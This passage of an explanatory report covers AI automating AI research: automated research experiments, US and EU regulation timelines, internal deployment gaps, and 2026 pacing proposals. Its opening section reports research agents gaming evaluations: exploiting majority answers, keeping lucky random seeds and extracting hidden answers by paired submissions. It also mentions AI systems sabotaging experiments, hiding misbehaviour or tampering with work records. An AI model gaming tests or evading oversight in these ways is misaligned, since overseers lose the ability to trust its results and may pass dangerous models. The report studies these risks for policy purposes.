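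People contributed more than the headline result suggests. They gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. When they didn't, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers, and ended with a lower score. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a person had played. That seems too strong, because people also chose the problem, built the tests and closed loopholes as the agents found them. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in safety research.

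The agents' methods did not all work elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics but not coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Performance rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to get useful judgements from the larger model, so a better attempt might succeed. Still, transfer to a larger model matters most for safety during a short interval, because researchers would be developing methods on one generation of AI to use on a much stronger one.

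A later Anthropic study was more encouraging. Its automated researchers looked for training methods to reduce ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's rules. Their methods improved safety scores without making the model less capable, and outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. The best method also worked in a separate test of the model's behaviour over long conversations, and on a model 4.5 times larger. However, the jump from human-level to superhuman AI could be much bigger than that, and the study covered only failures that people already knew how to measure.

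### Trusting and checking the work

If people plan to have AI make its successors safe, they must be able to tell when its results are sound. The agents in the first experiment often raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak model. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

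The agents also found a way to extract the hidden answers. An agent would submit two versions of its predictions that differed on only one question. Whichever version scored higher contained the correct answer to that question. The agents used this trick on the five questions they were least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these methods of cheating, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. An agent doesn't have to be hostile to behave this way, and if its task were to make a new model pass a safety test, it could cheat in the same way and produce a model that passed but was still dangerous.

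Wen and colleagues could catch the cheating partly because they had the correct answers. Their "strong" model was far weaker than a person, so people could label the data and measure how well each method had done. Nobody will have the correct answers to many questions about superhuman AI, such as whether a plan it proposes would have harmful effects ten years later. Even complete success in the experiment could therefore leave doubt about whether the method would work on such questions.

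Testing one AI agent may not be enough to show that many of them will be safe together. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A company might test one AI researcher thoroughly, find it trustworthy, and then run a million of them together under conditions it had never tested.

Humans could still check a lot of AI research, because checking an idea is often quicker than coming up with it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising them. If checking a project takes a tenth of the time needed to do it, the same number of people can keep up with ten times as much research. If there is 100 times as much, they can check only a tenth of it, and other AI systems have to check the rest.

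Chan and colleagues point out that reliable oversight by AI remains unsolved. One approach would be for people to check a system they still understand, which would then check a slightly stronger one, and so on. This needs a general solution to the problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents. Wen and colleagues think such a solution would also help with safety questions that have no clear score. A company would need the method working before it relied on systems too advanced for people to check directly. If human-level AI spent its first months mainly on capabilities, the opportunity to develop the method in time could pass before safety researchers had made much use of it.

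So far, people can follow the agents' ideas. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if companies reward AI only for results, and they suggest training agents to make their work understandable as well. That training would have to succeed while people can still follow the research well enough to tell whether an explanation is true.

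## What a short interval means for laws and regulators

AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it, and companies then need time to comply. If AI went from human level to superhuman in six months, a law first proposed at the start of that period would almost certainly come too late.

### How long rule-making takes

A government has to notice a problem, draft a rule, pass it, wait for it to take effect and then enforce it. The US Congress spent much of 2026 on the early steps. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the American debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Before that, the Trump administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a 269-page discussion draft, and on 23 July they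 introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls those seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress still had not passed the FRONTIER Act in early December.

The delay before an AI law takes effect varies widely. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, took effect about three months after the governor signed it, according to the dates in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026). Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill still in draft, would take 18 months to start. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this delay the bill's biggest problem in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

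| Step | Real case | Time | Share of a 6-month interval | Share of an 18-month interval | Share of a 5-year interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Mythos announcement to federal discussion draft | about 2 months | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| Drafting | Discussion draft to FRONTIER Act | 7 weeks | 27% | 9% | 3% |
| Passing | FRONTIER Act, unfinished on 4 December | over 4 months | over 70% | over 24% | over 7% |
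| Taking effect, fast | SB 53 | 3 months | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| Taking effect, slow | SAFE AI Act draft | 18 months | 300% | 100% | 30% |
| Enforcing | Wait for a quarterly report under SB 53 | up to 3 months | 50% | 17% | 5% |

The steps add up to at least 14 months with California's short waiting period and at least 29 months with the SAFE AI Act's. A five-year interval is long enough for either, and for correcting a law that turns out badly. An 18-month interval is long enough only for the 14-month version, and a six-month interval is too short for both. These totals are too low because Congress has not finished the passing step, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

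Legislators can start work before the interval begins, but they would need to start soon. Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, which would be extraordinarily quick. Most of its measures would take effect in July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. If it arrived that December and the interval lasted six months, superhuman AI would exist by June 2028, a month before most of the measures took effect. If the interval lasted 18 months, those measures would apply for only the last 11 months.

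### Systems that outsiders never see

A law can be in force and still not cover a company's most capable AI systems. Product safety rules usually assume that a company finishes a product before selling it, and that the danger begins when customers get it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI laws have inherited this assumption. A company automating its research would use its best system on its own work first, and might never sell it.

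Regulators learn about a released model from its users, researchers who test it, journalists and competitors. A model that stays inside the company produces none of this evidence. It may also have fewer safeguards, since companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An internal research system might also be able to change experimental code or launch training runs.

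This can leave officials unable to use the powers they have. They can't demand information about a system until they establish that the law covers it, but establishing that may require the same information, such as how much computing power the system used or what it can do. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy ask companies for code, training data and the models themselves, but officials would still have to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model leaves the company's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the bill's other rules for years without anyone finding out, unless an employee spoke up.

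A short interval makes this much worse, because years' worth of progress could take place between one public release and the next.

### What existing rules require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use. The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use too, and a voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison.

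| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, with extra duties for "extensive" use | Same as California | Probably, as a system put into service for the company's "own use" |
| What do regulators receive? | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Same as California | A high-level safety framework, and detailed reports on models placed on the market |
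| When must companies report serious incidents? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Throughout the model's life |
| What triggers a new assessment or disclosure? | Changes the company has defined as substantial | Same as California | Changes the company judges to be material |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It is unclear whether five researchers running agents day and night would count, or whether it would take five thousand employees asking a few questions a week. Developers send regulators summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them.

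New York's law requires large developers to register every two years, so officials there at least know which companies to watch. California's law has no register, but unlike New York's, it protects certain employees who report risks.

Quarterly reports suit products that change a few times a year. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses an internal system in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. If progress became ten times faster, three months would bring as much of it as two and a half years did before.

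The EU code handles this better on paper. It requires companies to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has gained tools or more computing power to run on. But the company decides which changes are material, and the rules may not cover internal models at all. Kwon and Casper, drawing on legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, argue that they mostly do. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a system that helps build commercial models should not qualify. They also cite a passage in the Act's preamble that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The passage makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A company might claim this exception for its automated researchers, but it would be hard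 to argue that they were not essential to its next product.

None of this is a rule about automated research. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either inadequately cover the use of AI in research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that California will need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

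### The bills before Congress

Three federal bills would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some new state laws, so leaving stronger ones in place is a large change in a few months.

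| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Government approval before release | Government standards, with testing before internal or external use |

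The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing a short interval because it covers internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, but it is a discussion draft. Targeted News Service dates its text to 2 December 2026.

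### Reporting how much research AI does

Regulators who want to know whether an interval has begun need numbers from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and pick out four as promising for confidential reports to governments:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour
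- how the company divides its computing power among different activities
- how much of its research budget goes on computing rather than people

No single measure is enough to show whether AI is replacing researchers. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $8 billion on computing, so computing takes 80% of the budget. If computing rises to $18 billion and staff spending stays the same, computing's share reaches 90%. That could mean AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company has started a bigger training run. Figures on how the company uses its computing power would help distinguish the two explanations, since automation should shift more of it towards running AI researchers. They would also help economists estimate whether the research loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

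Other combinations would warn of weakening oversight. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, people would be relying on it more when its work needed more checking. The count of sabotage attempts is harder to interpret, because companies that look carefully will find more attempts than companies that don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests adding a standard test that measures what share of a fixed set of research engineering tasks AI agents can complete, which would make companies easier to compare.

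Companies have good reason to keep some of this secret, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect industry-wide totals instead. Totals would protect secrets but could hide a sharp acceleration at one company, the event regulators most need to see. If one of five equal companies began to progress ten times as fast and the others did not change, the industry average would rise to only 2.8 times its old level. To detect this, at least one agency would need each company's own figures.

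### Triggers written in advance

In a short interval, reports are of little use if officials must ask for a new law before acting on them. Legislators could instead pass laws whose duties take effect only when a measurable event occurs, in line with the advance preparation that Chan and colleagues recommend.

Suppose a law passed in early 2026 had required any company to admit government evaluators within two weeks after AI completed a quarter of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, so the evaluators would have arrived by September. At that point, the House had not voted on any of that summer's AI bills.

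It is hard to choose a triggering event that companies can't easily avoid. A company near the threshold in this example could have employees click "approve" more often and call it close supervision. Kwon and Casper compare triggers based on what a system does, such as work the company depends on, with mechanical ones, such as the total computing power used to run it. Triggers based on what a system does fit the risk better, but regulators have to rely on the company's own description. Computing power is easier to verify, but it may not reflect how dangerous the system is.

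A fixed computing threshold would also become less useful during the interval, as better software let a company do more research with the same computing power. The threshold would have to fall as software improved, or a regulator would need the authority to change it without new legislation. The SAFE AI Act would allow such changes because it leaves the limits to CAISI.

### Assessors inside the companies

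Outside assessors who work inside a company could see changes as they happen. The usual models are large banks and American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

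Both sets of agreements are voluntary. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for a law requiring independent monitors at every company.

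The White House has moved faster than Congress, but it has also relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. That deadline was three months after the signing, about as fast as SB 53. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to apply.

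Having an assessor present does not by itself change what a company does. If METR's staff saw that a model was unsafe to use for research, they could tell Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public. Under the SAFE AI Act, by contrast, evaluators would work for a government that could block the model.

### Emergency powers and plans

Emergency powers could cover part of the 18-month wait. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order a halt almost as soon as it passed. Other bills would grant similar powers, including one from July that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

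An order to stop an AI system is only the start of a response. Suppose an assessor reports that AI systems doing research at a company have begun to tamper with their own work records. Someone has to decide whether the report is credible, find out which data centres are running the systems, and reach people who can stop them. Those data centres may also run software for hospitals and banks. Chan and colleagues recommend that officials work out procedures with companies and data centre operators in advance, including ways to pause particular research workloads. They also want governments to keep emergency plans for loss of control, job losses and international instability.

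Ordinary penalties would offer limited protection if the interval were short. The threat of a fine may deter a company beforehand, but a court that imposes one a year later can't undo what happened during a six-month interval. A ban on releasing products would also have less effect on a company that benefited mainly from using its AI internally.

### The risk of aiming at the wrong thing

Rules that legislators write early may not cover the dangers that eventually emerge. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added later. A month after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, already wanted to add language on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER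 Act*).

For this reason, many people prefer laws that mainly produce information. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds. They argue that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late could leave serious risks unaddressed, so the law first gathers evidence for later policies. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, favors relying on competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. He thinks any attempt to write perfect rules and freeze them will fail.

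These arguments are persuasive if the interval is long, but starting by gathering evidence assumes there will be time for a second law. Based on the actual lead times above, getting from a draft to a law in force takes at least nine months, even with California's short waiting period, so legislators could do little with evidence that arrived during a six-month interval. Triggers and delegated powers avoid a second round of legislation. If they are poorly targeted, they do less harm when the duty they activate is an inspection rather than a ban.

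Delegating to an agency works only if the agency can do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed requirement that companies pass a government check before release would constrain them only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. It adds that with only about five leading companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. But experts are scarce, and companies compete for them. Since contributing to the Carnegie study of SB 53, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California emergency office, which can receive reports under the law.

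### Favouritism and secrecy

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for stopping dangerous research could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. If the interval is short, even a three-month halt could put a rival far behind. The favoured company and the officials close to it could then gain the kind of unchecked power that the rules were meant to prevent.

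Companies may also shape the rules in their own interest. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

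Legislators could limit favouritism by requiring officials to give written reasons for ordering a halt and to apply the same test to every company, and by letting a court review the order. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. Because review takes time, the order would have to stay in force until the court ruled, and an innocent company would bear the cost of the delay.

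Secrecy creates a different problem for assessors. Suppose they find that AI's share of a company's research has jumped from 30% to 80% in a month. Policymakers would urgently need that figure, but competitors would want it too, so the company would have a plausible commercial reason to redact it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment. If the interval is short, releasing the figure late could do as much harm as redacting it.

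Assessors could avoid part of this conflict by giving the full report to a government agency and a redacted one to the public. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already see confidential information without publishing it. The public would still have to trust the agency, and the agency would need staff who could understand the report and act on it within days.

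## Ways to lengthen the interval, and their costs

A longer interval would give rules and assessors more time to work, and the interval's length is partly a choice. Most forecasts of a short interval assume that companies go as fast as they can.

Suppose human-level AI is 12 months away, superhuman AI would take another four years at the earlier pace, and automated research makes progress ten times as fast. If nobody intervenes, the interval between the two lasts 4.8 months. The table shows how different measures would change its length.

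| Measure | Human-level AI arrives | Superhuman AI arrives | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 12 | month 16.8 | 4.8 months |
| Six-month halt now | month 18 | month 22.8 | 4.8 months |
| Six-month pause at human level | month 12 | month 22.8 | 10.8 months |
| Speed limit of three times the earlier pace, from human level on | month 12 | month 28 | 16 months |
| Safety conditions on automated research | month 12 | depends on how soon companies meet them | 4.8 months or more |

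A six-month halt now and a six-month pause once AI reaches human level would both postpone superhuman AI by six months, but only the later pause would give people more time with human-level AI. A speed limit would also spread progress out, so each new system could be a smaller step. The effect of safety conditions is the hardest to predict because it depends on how long companies take to meet them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could let development continue only if, for example, companies monitor their automated research well enough. Such a condition might delay a company by only a week, or it might amount to a ban if nobody knew how to meet it.

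In 2026, people who wanted a slowdown mostly talked about "pacing" AI. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as adjusting the speed of AI development to how well security and institutions are keeping up. Leicht thinks a full pause would be a blunder because progress would later resume from a worse position. But he also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

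### The value of a month at human level

If a pause delays development by six months whenever it happens, companies should pause when the extra time is most useful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought early AGI followed by a slow takeoff was the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two people outside OpenAI, sets out the case for this view. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing what they would be like. Legislators, who often respond to problems after they appear, would have actual problems to respond to. The public could learn to use the new systems and to cope with their harms. It might even be worth reaching human-level AI sooner if that made the interval longer.

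One reader of the post guessed, without data, that a pause now would gain six months at the current level of AI but lose three months at a higher level. The pause would then lose more than it gained if a later month were worth more than twice as much as an earlier one. Another reader thought, also without data, that time during takeoff was worth ten times as much as time before it for alignment research.

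The true ratio probably differs by kind of work. A month with millions of AI researchers could produce far more safety research than a month today, if the company assigned them to it and could trust the results. But building a vaccine factory or training inspectors takes about as long after human-level AI as before it. A six-month pause at human level is too short for a job that takes two years, so for such work earlier months are more useful, because people can finish before the danger arrives.

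Pausing at human level is also riskier than pausing earlier. The company already has a system that thieves would want and that may be misaligned, and competitors have more to gain by carrying on. The pause will start late if nobody recognises when AI reaches human level.

Another reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurried to human-level AI hoping for a long interval might get a short one, and it would also have lost the months it gave up by hurrying. Saving a pause until AI reaches human level therefore makes fairly good sense for safety research on the strongest systems, but it is a poor reason to go faster now.

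### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Companies need an agreed sign that it is time for extra caution. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than more compute or other inputs.

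Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research before it published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Publicly, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

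METR also read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator in it implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than Anthropic's "less than two". In its November review, METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

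METR's main estimate of the acceleration had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have distinguished 1.97 from 2. A company could avoid this argument by acting once 2 falls within the margin of error, though this would cause some false alarms.

In May, METR had also faulted the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, which had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

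Other companies have set different thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have one level for accelerating research and another for automating it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) proposed two thresholds after a workshop with 20 participants from several countries.

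| Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months |
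| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Clymer and colleagues, automation | Giving up AI agents would cost a company more output than laying off half its researchers and engineers |
| Clymer and colleagues, rapid improvement | AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help |

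Clymer and colleagues use "quickly" to mean within about a year, and "catastrophic" to mean able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Google DeepMind's automation level is close to human-level AI as defined here, while AI would normally reach Anthropic's threshold earlier.

OpenAI wrote that it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. One test for that level is whether progress has become five times as fast. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm this, it would meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. The other test is whether an AI is a superhuman research scientist, which could give an earlier signal if OpenAI recognised such an AI.

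Clymer and colleagues also proposed four minimum safeguards. Before AI agents automate most research, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute. Before agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic levels, developers should promptly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and secure their software against theft by people or AI. Most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, according to the paper. A company that began in April 2025 would therefore not finish most of these preparations before April 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human researchers.

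Companies can also loosen their own rules. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's revised policy committed it to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but left it much less constrained than before. A promise to match rivals' safety efforts requires little if those efforts are weak.

### The pacing debate of 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt development of the most advanced AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

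The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. It argues that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

AI Futures Project responded with specific proposals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think the government could require American companies to slow down with almost no further preparation. They suggest starting with simple measures and moving to more difficult ones:

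- a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies publish (perhaps 25%)
- a ban on using the newest models for AI research, perhaps until nine months after they finish training
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors to estimate it

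They would choose only one of the middle two. They consider a risk ceiling ideal if governments can implement it well, because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods. But a ceiling of 1% a month would still allow a total risk of about 11% over a year, and assessors have no reliable way to measure such a risk.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that companies had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping chip export controls.

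*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, sets out principles for a law. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

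Anthropic also took two steps on its own. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but he revised that to 85 after the second essay.

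### How much time the proposals would gain

AI Futures Project has estimated how long several of these measures would delay later milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | AI Futures Project | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
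| 14-day wait for every model | AI Futures Project | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | AI Futures Project | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
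| 15% limit on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | AI Futures Project | about 1 year to the intelligence explosion |

Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay gains so little because it holds up one training run while research continues. Researchers and their existing AI systems keep finding improvements, so the postponed run can start with better methods. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it improves by about 24% in six weeks.

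The company loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model made research 6% faster than the current one does, six weeks without it would delay research by about two and a half days. A bigger improvement between models would mean a longer delay, such as two weeks if the new model made research 50% faster.

AI Futures Project thinks its estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safety work Anthropic does in those six weeks. Amodei wanted the time for security and alignment, and that time could be useful even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

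Waiting periods lengthen the interval more because they slow every round of the research loop. Suppose six new models separate human-level from superhuman AI, and each does research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 60-day wait, the company works at two thirds of the speed the new model would allow, so it loses 20 days. Six such waits add 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126. If research stopped during each wait, the delay would be 360 days.

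AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by two months and the later milestone by 3.5 to 5 months. The interval between them would therefore grow by only about 1.5 to 3 months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

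Limiting compute slows research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log what their chips do, sort the work into categories, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company shifts its compute from 64% for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers to 19% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers.

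This delay is also temporary. If the company's total compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the world's supply has, 15% of it would equal the original 64% after about 15 months. The limit would then have to fall below 15% to keep research compute under its old level. Larsen and Dean think the year they expect to gain probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up a more lasting policy.

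Companies would also have strong reasons to disguise capabilities research. In the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% limit could use 21%, which is 40% more than allowed.

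*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates compute caps as slightly better than deployment lags. Caps slow research immediately, but lags have more effect in the long run, so the best policy might combine them.

### Rivals that carry on

If one company slows down, its competitors may pass it. A law could bind every company in a country, but not companies abroad. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

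Parrack estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and regards this as a more important advantage than being a few months ahead in research. If American companies cut capabilities research to 15% of their compute while Chinese companies kept theirs at 64%, the American companies would still use about twice as much compute for capabilities research (9 × 0.15 = 1.35 times China's total compute, against 0.64).

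Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the US could not. If five American companies split the 1.35 equally, each would have 0.27, less than half as much as a single Chinese project. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. But an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

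Lifland doubts that it would be enough for the United States to act alone, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei seems to think much less time would be enough. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligent AI safe, and a bigger lead in compute would not resolve that disagreement.

### Compute that builds up during a pause

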